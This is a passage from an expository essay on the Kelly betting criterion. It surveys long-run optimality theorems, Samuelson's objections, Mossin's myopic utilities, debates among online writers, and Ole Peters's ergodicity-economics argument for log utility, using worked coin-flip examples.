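He did solve the problem of reaching a target by a deadline. At even odds, a bettor can choose stakes that leave them with the target sum after certain sequences of heads and tails and nothing after the others. The share of sequences they can cover is their current wealth divided by the target. Someone with $100 who wants $400 after three flips can cover two of the eight sequences, so they should choose two of the most likely ones, which together have a 36% chance.

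Over 100 flips, this strategy has an 82% chance of turning $100 into at least $749, compared with 54% for the Kelly rule. It can also produce a median of about $4,400, nearly six times the Kelly bettor's, by leaving the bettor with nothing in almost all the other cases. The Kelly rule therefore doesn't maximise median wealth over a limited number of bets unless the comparison is restricted to strategies like fixed stakes.

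Breiman proved that, as the number of flips increases, the gap between the Kelly rule's chance of reaching a target by the deadline and the best possible chance shrinks to zero for every target. After 10,000 flips, the Kelly bettor has about a 50% chance of reaching the Kelly median, compared with about 58% for the best strategy. No strategy's median wealth can keep growing at a higher exponential rate than the Kelly bettor's, because of the limit on a rival's chance of having many times the Kelly bettor's wealth.

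### Can anyone beat the Kelly rule more than half the time?

A strategy can beat the Kelly rule more than half the time, although the results about long series of bets have encouraged the stronger claim that none can. In a single flip of the 60% coin, someone who stakes 21% of $100 has $121 if it lands heads, while the Kelly bettor has $120. The 21% bettor therefore finishes ahead 60% of the time.

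With more flips, a rival can have much more than a 60% chance of finishing ahead of the Kelly bettor. Suppose they stake 21% on the first flip. If it lands heads, they are ahead, and they copy the Kelly bettor from then on to keep their lead. If it lands tails, they have $79 to the Kelly bettor's $80, so they stake 21.6% on the next flip, which is just enough to put them ahead if it lands heads. If they keep losing, they stake 24.1%, then 30.8%, then 51.1%. After five flips, they are behind only if every flip landed tails, which happens about 1% of the time.

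The expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is still 1. The rival usually finishes less than 1% ahead, but in the 1% of cases where they lose, they have only about half as much as the Kelly bettor. The theorem allows a rival to have a high chance of finishing slightly ahead, but not far ahead.

Bell and Cover, in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (1980, reprinted in 2011), found a contest in which one half is the limit. Two investors start with the same amount, and each wants to finish with more than the other. Before investing, each may exchange their starting money for a random amount with the same expected value. The best strategy for both is to exchange it for an amount drawn uniformly between zero and twice the starting sum, then invest the result by the Kelly rule.

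In the running example, the Kelly bettor swaps $100 for a random sum between $0 and $200, all equally likely, and stakes 20% of it. The rival keeps $100 and stakes 21%. If the coin lands heads, the Kelly bettor finishes ahead if they drew more than $100.83, which has a chance of about 49.6%. If it lands tails, they need to have drawn more than $98.75, which has a chance of about 50.6%. Weighting these by the 60% chance of heads and the 40% chance of tails gives the Kelly bettor exactly a 50% chance of finishing ahead.

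The lecture notes *Solving Games* give a short proof for a version of this contest without investments. The chance that a random sum between $0 and $200 is below any amount z is at most z/200, so a rival whose expected amount is $100 wins with probability at most 100/200 = 1/2. The same argument works with investments if z is the rival's final wealth divided by the Kelly bettor's final wealth per dollar invested. By the expected-ratio theorem, z averages at most $100, even if the rival has also exchanged their starting money for a random sum.

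The exchange is essential because, if the Kelly bettor kept their $100, a rival could swap their own $100 for a 99% chance of $101.01 and a 1% chance of nothing. The rival could then copy the Kelly bettor's stakes and finish ahead 99% of the time without any skill at betting.

In 1988, Bell and Cover extended the result to several rounds and to other goals that depend on the ratio of the two investors' wealth. Each player should invest by the Kelly rule whatever the goal, and only the random exchange depends on it. If the goal is to maximise the expected ratio, no exchange is needed. They concluded that there is no essential conflict between doing well in the short term and doing well in the long run. Stiffelman similarly calls the Kelly rule "competitively optimal, even over the short term". But to limit a rival's chance of winning to one half, the investor has to gamble with their starting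 money first, which someone with log utility would hate to do. For a Kelly bettor, exchanging $100 for a random sum between $0 and $200 is as bad as losing more than a quarter of their wealth, because the random sum has a certainty equivalent of only $73.58.

### What the theorems need

The long-run theorems assume that returns multiply, stakes can grow and shrink with wealth, the odds are known and there are many bets. Kelly gives the example of a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but can't reinvest his winnings, so he has no compound growth to maximise.

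A limit on stakes has a similar effect. Suppose a casino takes no bets above $50, and one bettor wants to stake 10% of their wealth on each flip while another wants to stake 20%. Once both are rich enough, they both stake $50 on every flip. They win and lose the same amounts, so the dollar gap between them stays the same while their fortunes grow, and the ratio of their fortunes approaches 1. Breiman also assumes that money is infinitely divisible, so that a bettor can always make a smaller bet after a loss.

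Misjudging the odds can remove the advantage completely. If the coin really lands heads 55% of the time, the Kelly stake is 10%, which gains about 0.5% per flip. A bettor who thinks the chance is 60% and stakes 20% has a growth rate slightly below zero, and higher stakes reduce it further. Thorp notes that above the stake at which the growth rate is zero, wealth shrinks towards nothing with probability 1. At exactly that stake, wealth keeps swinging between arbitrarily large and arbitrarily small amounts.

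The bets don't have to be identical or independent. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, proved that maximising the expected log return on each bet, given everything known at the time, is optimal in the long run. The result holds for any distribution of returns. But the bettor has to know how earlier results affect the chances of later ones, which is difficult for an investor in the stock market.

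### When do Kelly bettors come to hold most of the wealth?

The theorems above don't quite show that Kelly bettors' faster growth would eventually leave them owning nearly everything. The theorems assume that the odds stay the same however rich the bettors become, but in a market, investors' own money affects prices.

In a simple market, two people start with $100 each and bet all their money on every flip of the 60% coin, dividing it between heads and tails. They split the whole pool in proportion to their winning bets. The Kelly bettor puts 60% on heads. The other person believes the coin is fair and puts 50% on heads. On the first flip, $110 of the $200 is on heads, so the market price implies a 55% chance of heads. If that flip lands heads, the Kelly bettor has $109.09 and the other person has $90.91.

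Heads multiplies the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other person's by 60/50, or 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 40/50, or 0.8, whatever the price. Staking 20% of one's wealth on heads at even odds multiplies that wealth by the same factors. After 100 flips, the Kelly bettor typically has 7.49 times as much as the other person, or 88% of all the money, and the market price implies a 58.8% chance of heads. In the long run, the Kelly bettor's share approaches 100% and the price approaches the true probability.

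Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in a more general market in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992). If all investors reinvest the same share of their wealth, those who maximise expected log wealth with accurate beliefs come to dominate. But a Kelly bettor with inaccurate beliefs can lose out. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a Kelly bettor who thinks the chance is 70% will gradually lose their money to one who thinks it is 50%, because the first bettor's error reduces growth more. Accurate beliefs also aren't enough without a suitable attitude to risk. Someone who maximises expected money and knows the chance is 60% bets everything on heads whenever the price is below 60%, and loses it all the first time the coin lands tails.

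Spending also affects who ends up with the money. Suppose the Kelly bettor in the simple market spends 3% of their wealth after each flip and the other person spends nothing. The Kelly bettor's advantage from better bets is only about 2% per flip, so the other person ends up with nearly all the money despite having the wrong beliefs.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley let investors choose how much to save as well as how to invest. They assumed that markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible outcome, and that the economy's total resources are bounded. Who survives in the long run then depends on how accurate people's beliefs are and how much they value the future, not on how risk-averse they are. An investor who is much more cautious than a Kelly bettor can survive because they also adjust how much they save. When markets are incomplete,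 attitudes to risk can matter again, and investors with accurate beliefs may not survive.

Someone who cares about their share of the total wealth may also have reason to depart from the Kelly rule. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, found that the rule maximises relative wealth only under certain conditions, and that an investor's initial share of the wealth affects how far they should depart from it. Suppose a bettor on the 60% coin at fixed even odds wants to maximise their expected share of the combined wealth after one flip, and their only rival keeps $100 in cash. A bettor with w dollars has a share of w/(w + 100), which is the bounded utility function discussed earlier. They should therefore bet more than the Kelly stake when they are much poorer than the rival, and less when they are much richer. If the rival follows the Kelly rule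 instead, the bettor's best stake is 20% whatever their wealth.

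## Whether repeated betting is a reason to use log utility

Over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than someone who keeps staking a different fraction. Many people conclude that anyone who expects to make a lot of bets should follow the Kelly rule, and so act as if they had log utility, whatever their actual utility function.

### The argument from the long run

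The argument has two premises:

- Over a long series of bets, the Kelly rule is almost certain to leave a bettor with more money than any substantially different strategy.
- Everyone prefers more money to less.

It concludes that everyone who faces a long series of bets should follow the Kelly rule.

In an early version of this argument, Latané (1959) proposed that investors choose the portfolio with the greatest chance of being worth more than any other after many years. As the number of years grows, this chance approaches 1 for the portfolio with the highest geometric mean return, which a Kelly bettor would hold. In another paper that year, Latané made an exception for unique choices. If someone is deciding whether to risk their fortune and their life on a single venture, it doesn't help them to know that taking such risks often would almost certainly ruin them.

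The premises are true, at least with the qualifications that Breiman's theorem needs, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A bettor can be almost certain to end up with more money, but have only slightly more in most cases and far less in the rest. Whether the bettor should prefer that depends on their utility function.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

Paul Samuelson made this objection for decades. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, describes offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on a coin toss. They could choose the side, and would win $200 if right and lose $100 if wrong. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. He would then come out ahead if he called at least 34 tosses correctly, and the chance of that is more than 99%.

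Samuelson proved that this is a mistake for an expected utility maximiser who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, the colleague will then have an amount of money at which he would refuse a single toss, so he would be better off without the 100th. The 99th toss then becomes the last one, so he should drop it for the same reason, and so on back to the first.

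The condition about levels of wealth matters because, as Samuelson added in a footnote, someone who refuses a single bet might reasonably accept a long series if they would accept the bet once they were richer. For example, a Kelly bettor with $195 would refuse one toss, because it is worth only $193.71 to them. But if they can have a second toss after winning the first, they should play. After a win they would have $395 and would want to bet again, which makes the whole game worth about $199.50. Ross (1999) argued that accepting a long series of good bets is both consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual.

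Samuelson thought his colleague wanted to divide the risk rather than repeat it. If he had asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2, he would have had the same near-certainty of a profit and could have lost at most $100, compared with $10,000 for 100 bets of the original size. Any smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small enough range, so every expected utility maximiser with such a curve will accept a favourable bet if the stake is small enough.

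He also considered replacing expected utility with the rule that Latané's argument suggests, choosing whichever option is more likely to leave you better off. This rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose option X has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, option Y is to do nothing, and option Z has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z. But if the results of X and Z are independent, Z does better than X unless X wins and Z loses, which has a 26% chance of happening. The rule therefore ranks Z above X, because Z has a 74% chance of doing better.

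### Why an expected-money maximiser always stakes everything

Having many bets ahead is not in itself a reason for someone whose utility is linear in money to protect their bankroll. This contradicts a common version of the argument from repetition, which holds that maximising expected money makes sense for one bet but not for a long series of them.

Start with the last flip of the 60% coin. A bettor with w dollars who stakes x of them has an expected final wealth of

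0.6·(w + x) + 0.4·(w − x) = w + 0.2x

so they should stake everything, which gives an expected 1.2w. With two flips left, every dollar they have after the first flip will therefore be worth 1.2 dollars to them. Their expected final wealth is 1.2·(w + 0.2x), which is again highest when they stake everything. The same step works for three flips, four flips and so on. With n flips left, the best they can do is an expected 1.2ⁿ·w, and they reach it only by staking everything every time. If they could borrow, they would stake even more, as *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* points out.

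In the online dialogue *When and why should you use the Kelly criterion?*, Garrett Baker at first denied this. He thought that a bettor with linear utility should stake less in early rounds, because money lost early can't earn anything later, and that their stakes would approach Kelly's as the game got longer. Another participant, philh, disagreed, and Baker changed his mind when he tried to prove his claim by working backwards. He was right that a dollar is worth more when there are more bets to come, but this applies equally to dollars won and dollars lost.

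The third participant, River, had argued that betting more than the Kelly stake concentrates the money in an ever smaller share of the possible outcomes, until in the limit the bettor has infinite wealth with probability zero. A bettor who stakes everything in an endless game does go broke with probability 1, but such a game has no final wealth whose expected value the bettor could maximise. A Kelly bettor's wealth grows without limit in an endless game, and philh pointed out that so does the wealth of someone who follows the Kelly rule but caps each stake at $1, so infinite wealth doesn't show which of them did better.

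### Derived utility and Mossin's result

Linear utility might be a special case. Perhaps most risk-averse people would act more like Kelly bettors as the number of bets increased.

The Norwegian economist Jan Mossin supplied the tools to test this in 1968. He defined a derived utility function, which measures how much the bettor's current wealth is worth to them given the bets still to come. If Jₙ(w) is the derived utility of w dollars with n bets left, then J₀ is the bettor's ordinary utility function u, and

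Jₙ(w) = the largest value, over all stake fractions f, of p·Jₙ₋₁(w(1 + f)) + q·Jₙ₋₁(w(1 − f))

Abram Demski gives an example in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021). Someone needs $5 for a bus and cares about nothing else, so their utility is 1 if they have at least $5 and 0 otherwise. A stranger then offers them a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin. The offer raises the value of having $2.50 from nothing to half the value of having $5, because they now have an even chance of catching the bus.

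Future bets can change the shape of a utility function without making it more like a logarithm. If the person at the bus stop could make many fair bets of any size, their chance of reaching $5 would approach their current wealth divided by $5. Their derived utility would then be almost a straight line up to $5, and they would be close to risk-neutral.

For some utility functions, future bets change nothing. Mossin called these functions myopic, because their owner can choose each bet correctly while ignoring the bets to come. With log utility, having one more bet simply adds the growth rate to derived utility:

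J₁(w) = ln w + g

With power utility, u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), one more bet multiplies derived utility by a positive constant k, which is the expected value of the wealth multiplier raised to the power 1 − γ:

J₁(w) = k·u(w)

Neither change affects how the bettor ranks gambles, so they make the same choice with a thousand bets left as with one.

*The Myopic Property in Decision Models* generalises Mossin's result. When returns are independent over time and proportional to the amount invested, only log and power utilities (including linear utility) are myopic. Only log utility is still myopic when earlier results affect later returns.

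Suppose heads on the first flip of the 60% coin gives the bettor one more bet, on a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, while tails ends the game. A Kelly bettor still stakes 20% on the first flip. Someone with square-root utility would stake 38.5% without the second bet, but stakes 57.4% with it, because money is more useful to them when they have a very good bet to put it on. A bettor with γ = 2 cuts their stake from 10.1% to 4.6%, because the second bet already makes them better off after heads, and they would rather have the extra money after tails. These two effects cancel out for log utility. This makes the Kelly rule unusually simple to follow, but it doesn't give someone with a different utility function a reason to adopt it.

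### The stake for each attitude to risk

To find the stake of a bettor with power utility at even odds, set the slope of expected utility to zero:

p·(1 + f)^(−γ) = q·(1 − f)^(−γ)

Rearranging gives (1 + f)/(1 − f) = (p/q)^(1/γ). Writing r for the right-hand side,

f = (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r = (p/q)^(1/γ)

On the 60% coin, p/q is 1.5. For log utility, γ = 1, so r = 1.5 and f = 0.5/2.5 = 20%, the Kelly stake. For square-root utility, r = 1.5² = 2.25 and f is about 38.5%. For γ = 2, r is the square root of 1.5 and f is about 10.1%. Because these utility functions are myopic, each bettor stakes the same fraction in every round.

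Ferguson and Gilstein (1985) solved the problem for any number of horses in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, and this formula is a special case of their result. In one of their examples, only two of the four horses offer a favourable bet. A Kelly bettor backs both and keeps 82% of their money in cash. Someone with γ = 2 backs the same two but keeps 91%, while someone with γ = 0.1, who is almost risk-neutral, keeps only 2.5%.

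The next table shows how much 100 flips of the 60% coin are worth to four bettors with $100 each, first if they choose their own stakes and then if they follow the Kelly rule. The values are certainty equivalents.

| Utility | γ | Own stake | Value with own stake | Value with Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 100% | $8.3 billion | $5,050 |
| Square root | ½ | 38.5% | $5,050 | $1,979 |
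| Logarithm | 1 | 20% | $749 | $749 |
| −1/w | 2 | 10.1% | $276 | $100 |

The last figure is exactly $100 and would be the same after any number of flips, so a bettor with γ = 2 gets no benefit from following the Kelly rule.

### Richer but worse off

Samuelson, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), accepted that a Kelly bettor is virtually certain to end up with more money than someone using a different strategy. He denied that this makes the rule best for a given number of bets, or even approximately best for a very large number. His counterexample was that for any power utility other than the logarithm, the Kelly rule is suboptimal for any number of bets and never becomes a good approximation to the best strategy.

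Over 100 flips, the Kelly bettor has about an 82% chance of finishing ahead of the square-root bettor, who stakes 38.5%. If the coin lands heads 60 times, the Kelly bettor finishes with $749 and the square-root bettor with $111. But with 69 heads, the Kelly bettor has about $28,800 and the square-root bettor about $164,000. Outcomes with at least 69 heads are rare, but they supply more than half of the square-root bettor's expected utility. As the number of flips increases, these lucky outcomes become rarer but pay more, so the square-root bettor still has good reason to stake 38.5%.

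Samuelson repeated the point in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted in 2011). He conceded in his opening sentence that the Kelly bettor would beat him, with probability approaching one, if he bet to suit his "own tastes for risk".

Samuelson was still arguing about it in letters to the finance professor William Ziemba nearly thirty years later. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, describes three investors from these letters. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has log utility and Harriet has utility −1/w, where w is wealth. Each can divide their wealth between cash and a stock that is equally likely to turn a dollar into $4 or 25 cents. Tom puts everything into the stock, Dick puts in half and Harriet puts in two ninths.

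If Harriet copies Dick and invests half her money for one period, that is as bad for her as throwing away 10% of her wealth and then investing the rest in her own way. Copying Dick is just as bad for Tom. Samuelson concluded that these losses compound with repetition rather than fade away. After 20 periods, following Dick's advice is as bad for either of them as throwing away 88% of their starting wealth.

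### Replies to Samuelson

Ziemba has used and taught Kelly betting for decades, but he calls Samuelson's points "theoretically correct" and agrees that maximising expected log wealth is best only for log utility. He adds that Kelly's supporters never claimed otherwise, and cites a 1972 paper by Thorp and Whitley which shows that different concave utility functions lead to different decisions. He also reports Mike Stutzer's suggestion that Samuelson was really criticising a claim by Latané, and that later readers wrongly extended his criticism to sounder work.

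Ziemba also agrees that making many bets does not rule out large losses. In one of his simulations, a Kelly bettor started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14%. Out of 1,000 runs, 166 ended with more than $100,000, but the worst ended with $18. He argues that the rule is still very useful to people who make many favourable bets and understand the risks. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as a tool, but it does not answer Samuelson's objection.

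Ziemba quotes a reply from Harry Markowitz, the economist who founded modern portfolio theory. If portfolio P has a higher growth rate than portfolio Q, then with probability 1, P eventually moves ahead of Q and stays ahead. Markowitz thought it reasonable to call this doing better in the long run, but accepted that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay might still prefer Q. He traced the dispute to Samuelson's assumption that the utility of a final sum stays the same however long the game lasts. If investors care instead about the rate at which their money grew, the Kelly rule becomes optimal as the game gets longer.

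Suppose the bettor with $100 wants to maximise the expected value of their average growth factor, which after n flips is (W/100)^(1/n), where W is their final wealth. This is a power utility with γ = 1 − 1/n, so the formula above gives their stake:

| Number of flips | γ | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 38.5% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 22.2% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 20.2% |

Their stake approaches Kelly's only because their utility function changes with the length of the game. After two flips, they would prefer an even chance of $100 or $350 to a sure $200, but after 100 flips they would prefer the sure $200. Samuelson considered the closely related aim of maximising the expected average compound return and called it arbitrary. Someone who judges fund managers by their annual growth rates might have this aim, but someone who is going to spend the money has no obvious reason to.

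Ziemba also cites David Luenberger, who studied investors with preferences over endless sequences of wealth. He found that some of them should maximise expected log wealth, while others should trade off the mean of log wealth against its variance. However, these investors are indifferent to any change that affects only finitely many periods, so the result doesn't apply to anyone who cares how much wealth they have at a particular time, such as when they retire.

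### Turnpike theorems

Mossin's result covers only utilities that keep exactly the same shape, but for many others, a long series of bets pushes people towards a common policy. Economists call the results that show this "turnpike theorems", after the toll roads that drivers use for most of a long journey, wherever they start and finish.

Suppose a bettor's wealth can grow without limit and their relative risk aversion approaches a constant γ as they get richer. Under fairly mild conditions, the more bets they have left, the closer their best stake gets to that of someone with power utility and the same γ. With many favourable bets ahead, the outcomes that matter to them mostly involve far more money than they have now, so the shape of their utility function at high wealth determines how they should bet today.

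Here is what this means for three bettors with $100 and the 60% coin:

| Utility | Stake with one flip left | γ at very high wealth | Stake with very many flips left |
|---|---|---|---|
| √w + 10·ln w | 23.8% | ½ | 38.5% |
| ln w − 100/w | 13.4% | 1 | 20% |
| w/(w + 100) | 20.2% | 2 | 10.1% |

Only the second bettor ends up following the Kelly rule. The third, whose utility is bounded, starts very close to it but moves away as the number of flips grows. Repetition therefore leads people to the Kelly rule only if their utility already resembles a logarithm at high wealth. Adding a fixed outside income to log utility doesn't affect the result, since ln(w + 10) is almost the same as ln w when w is large.

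The third bettor's utility is bounded, with a maximum of 1. After 1,000 flips, their expected utility is above 0.99 whether they stake 20% or 10.1% each time, so the Kelly rule reduces their expected utility very little in absolute terms. But as Samuelson pointed out, infinitely many other stakes near Kelly's also take such a bettor close to the maximum, so this is no reason to single out the Kelly rule. He added that the best strategy for someone with bounded utility usually takes more risk than the Kelly rule when they are poor and less when they are rich.

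### SimonM and Demski on repeated bets

Demski's post about the bus was a reply to SimonM's *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, which begins by stating three times that Kelly is about repeated bets. SimonM agreed that a Kelly bettor maximises log utility, but thought that people paid too much attention to this and too little to compounding. His example was a stock that is equally likely to rise 50% or fall 40% each day. An investor who puts everything into it loses 10% of their money after one good day and one bad day, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If they keep only 10% of their money in the stock, the same two days leave them 0.8% richer. SimonM concluded that people need to adjust their strategy to account for compounding.

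Demski replied that this depends on what they want. The stock raises expected wealth by 5% a day, so an expected-money maximiser would see nothing to adjust for. He argued that every good argument for the Kelly rule relies at some point on the assumption that utility is roughly logarithmic. In his first comments, he still expected people with diminishing returns to money to act more like Kelly bettors as the number of bets increased. SimonM had mentioned Mossin's paper, and reading it changed Demski's mind. (SimonM described Mossin's myopic utilities as a wide class, while Mossin emphasised how few there were. But even one besides the logarithm is enough to show that repetition doesn't lead everyone to the Kelly rule.)

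Not caring about the order of bets doesn't favour log utility. One commenter on SimonM's post looked for an argument that it does, suggesting that if a bettor doesn't care about order, their preferences should depend on a sum with one term for each bet, and that logarithms turn the growth of wealth into such a sum. This is true, but final wealth is the same whatever order the bets come in, so anyone who cares only about final wealth doesn't care about the order either, including someone who maximises expected money.

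### Aiming for a typical outcome

John Wentworth, whom Demski quotes, suggested a different basis for the rule. Maximising the most likely outcome, the median or any other fixed quantile of wealth leads to the Kelly rule, so someone who cares about typical outcomes rather than averages should follow it.

This is correct for fixed stakes over a very long series. If the coin lands heads h times in n flips, the fixed stake that would have made the most money is 2h/n − 1. To maximise a given quantile, the bettor finds the number of heads at that quantile and uses the matching stake:

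| Aim | Best fixed stake over 100 flips | Best fixed stake over 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 8% | 18.7% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| 90th percentile | 32% | 21.3% |

The stakes converge because the share of heads at every quantile approaches 60%. With few flips, the stakes can be very different. On a single flip, someone who maximises the median bets everything, since they have a 60% chance of doubling their money, while someone who maximises the 10th percentile bets nothing. And if the bettor can vary their stakes, then over 100 flips a strategy that ends in ruin almost half the time can have a much higher median than the Kelly rule.

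Demski's main objection is that quantiles are a poor guide to risk in general. Someone who maximises the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. If they had $100, they would trade it for a 51% chance of $101 and a 49% chance of nothing. Choosing a lower quantile, such as the 2nd percentile, avoids this, but the bettor then ignores almost all possible gains. And if there is an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster, every option looks equally bad. Demski notes that improving every quantile at once would be an excellent aim but usually isn't possible.

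He also argues that the Kelly rule's usual derivation gives too much weight to the most likely outcome. Suppose a fair coin triples the stake on heads and loses it on tails. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes half their money each time doubles it with every head and halves it with every tail, so after 50 heads and 50 tails they have $100 again. But 51 heads would give them $400 and 49 would give them $25, and each of these results is nearly as likely as 50 heads. The average of the two sums is $212.50. As the number of flips increases, the share of heads gets closer to one half, but the typical gap between the numbers of heads and tails grows, and each extra head still doubles the bettor's money.

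Demski accepts wanting to be richer than other people as one reason to follow the Kelly rule that doesn't depend on log utility. He and SimonM overstate this reason by claiming that no strategy can beat the Kelly rule more than half the time. That holds only in Bell and Cover's contest, where the Kelly bettor first exchanges their money for a random sum. Wanting to finish ahead over a long series of bets is still a reason to follow the rule, and philh defends Kelly betting on this basis in the dialogue with Baker. philh thinks it is a mistake to describe this aim as maximising a utility function of money.

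By the end of his post, Demski thought the case for the Kelly rule was much weaker than he had expected, though he still considered it a decent rule of thumb. His remaining argument is that when people see how a Kelly bettor and an expected-money maximiser behave over many bets, the first usually looks sensible and the second reckless, which suggests that their own utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. Imagining a long series of bets can therefore help people discover their attitude to risk. But the same exercise could equally lead a more cautious person to prefer a stake of 10%, and repeating the bets would not show that they were wrong.

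## The argument from time averages

The arguments from repetition all depended on what the bettor wants. The physicist Ole Peters thinks this is the wrong place to start. He and his colleagues have developed ergodicity economics, a research programme that tries to derive how people should bet from how their wealth changes over time. He and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann wrote in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* that "no utility function is needed". For bets that compound, they arrive at the Kelly rule.

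### Averages over people and averages over time

The results of a gamble can be averaged across many people who take it at the same time. Physicists call this the ensemble average, and it approaches the expected value as the number of people grows. The time average is instead one person's average change per round over many rounds. Peters calls a quantity ergodic if the two averages agree.

His standard example is a fair coin that adds 50% to a gambler's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. If many gamblers start with $100, about half have $150 after one round and half have $60, so the average is $105, and it grows by 5% every round. But a single gambler who keeps playing gets about as many heads as tails and, like the investor in SimonM's example, loses 10% with each head and tail. Over time, this multiplies their wealth by √0.9 per round, a loss of about 5.1%. After 100 rounds, a gambler's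 expected wealth is $13,150, but their median wealth is 52 cents and their chance of being ahead is 14%.

Peters and Gell-Mann accept that the ensemble average can matter to people who share their money. Suppose some gamblers each toss their own coin and split the total equally after every round. Over time, two people who do this lose only about 0.2% per round, three gain about 1.6%, and the growth rate approaches 5% as the group grows.

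They can stake less, though. If they put a fraction f of their wealth into the gamble each round and keep the rest in cash, their growth rate is

g(f) = ½·ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½·ln(1 − 0.4f)

The slope is zero when 0.5·(1 − 0.4f) = 0.4·(1 + 0.5f), which gives f = 25%. (Edge divided by odds doesn't give this figure directly, because a losing bet takes only 40% of the stake.) Here is what happens to $100 over 100 rounds:

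| Stake | Change per round over time | Median wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.6% | $186 | $346 |
| 50% | 0% | $100 | $1,181 |
| 75% | −1.9% | $15 | $3,970 |
| 100% | −5.1% | $0.52 | $13,150 |

None of this contradicts expected utility theory. For a Kelly bettor with $100, staking it all on one round is worth the same as having $94.87 for certain, so they would decline. *The Peters Paradox*, a post on the economist Roger Farmer's website, also argues that a person with log utility wouldn't take the series of bets that Peters offers. Both sides can explain why someone would turn the gamble down, but they disagree about whether the explanation has to mention that person's preferences about risk.

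### From time averages to the logarithm

Peters and Adamou (2018, revised September 2026) set out the argument in general form in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*. They assume that a person chooses the option whose probability of leaving them richer than any alternative approaches 1 as time passes.

The argument needs a measure of growth whose average over time approaches its expected value. In Peters's gamble, the dollars won or lost in each round depend on the gambler's current wealth, so the average dollar change doesn't approach the expected change in the first round. Peters and Adamou therefore look for an increasing function of wealth, v, whose change in each round has the same distribution whatever happened before. They call v the ergodicity transformation.

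By the law of large numbers, the average change in v over many rounds approaches the expected change in a single round. Since v rises with wealth, the option with the highest expected change in v is almost certain to leave the person richest in the long run.

The right v depends on how the gamble repeats. If each round multiplies wealth by a random factor r, then after n rounds

W = W₀·r₁·r₂·…·rₙ, so ln W = ln W₀ + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln rₙ

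Provided that the factors are independent and have the same distribution, so do the changes in ln W, and v is the logarithm. If each round instead adds a random sum d, then

W = W₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

and v is wealth itself.

Suppose a gambler with $100 faces a coin that adds $50 on heads and removes $40 on tails, however much they have. The first round is identical to the first round of Peters's gamble. But 50 heads and 50 tails now leave them with $600 rather than 52 cents, so on Peters's view they should accept this version and refuse the other at full stake. (The additive version assumes that they can borrow, since three tails in a row would leave them $20 in debt.)

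Peters and Adamou extend the method to other patterns of changes in wealth. If heads adds 1 to the square root of wealth and tails subtracts 0.5, someone with $100 moves to $121 or $90.25, while someone with $10,000 moves to $10,201 or about $9,900. The matching utility function is the square root, which Cramer proposed in 1728. Peters and Adamou prove that any utility function with a smooth enough inverse matches some pattern of changes in wealth.

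The result is the formula for expected utility with v in place of u, and they offer their derivation as an alternative to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In their view, the function reflects a person's circumstances rather than temperament. Someone who lives on wages and has no savings might face additive changes and should be risk-neutral, while someone with large investments faces multiplicative changes and should have log utility.

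However, many people have both wages and investments, and the method may not give an exact answer for them. Suppose someone adds $1,000 a month to savings that rise and fall by random percentages. Only the logarithm makes the random changes equally large at every level of wealth. But the $1,000 raises the logarithm of $10,000 far more than that of $1 million, so the total change in the logarithm still depends on wealth. Wealth that changes in this way fails the condition Peters and Adamou give for a transformation of their kind to exist.

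### Does choosing a growth rate already choose the logarithm?

*Meetup Notes*, an online discussion of Peters's work, suggests that his derivation may assume its conclusion. When wealth grows multiplicatively, the growth rate is the average change in log wealth, so choosing to maximise it already means choosing to maximise log wealth. Demski made a similar complaint about arguments for the Kelly rule in general.

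Peters and Adamou's version is less circular than this, because they start from a preference for almost certainly ending up richer and derive the logarithm from it. But Latané had started from much the same preference, and Samuelson's objection applies to both. Someone can accept that the Kelly rule will almost certainly leave them richer and still prefer other stakes.

Peters and Adamou also make a stronger claim, that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". They write that anyone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function is v. This is true of an expected-money maximiser who keeps putting everything into Peters's gamble, but not in general. On the 60% coin, a bettor whose utility is −1/w stakes 10.1% of their wealth and typically turns $100 into about $455 over 100 flips. Their wealth and utility both rise in the long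 run. The Kelly bettor's wealth grows faster, but the more cautious bettor wasn't trying to maximise growth.

Matthew Ford and John Kay argued in 2023 that Peters's theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and that its results are therefore trivial. Peters and several colleagues answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that uncertainty is large where their model applies.

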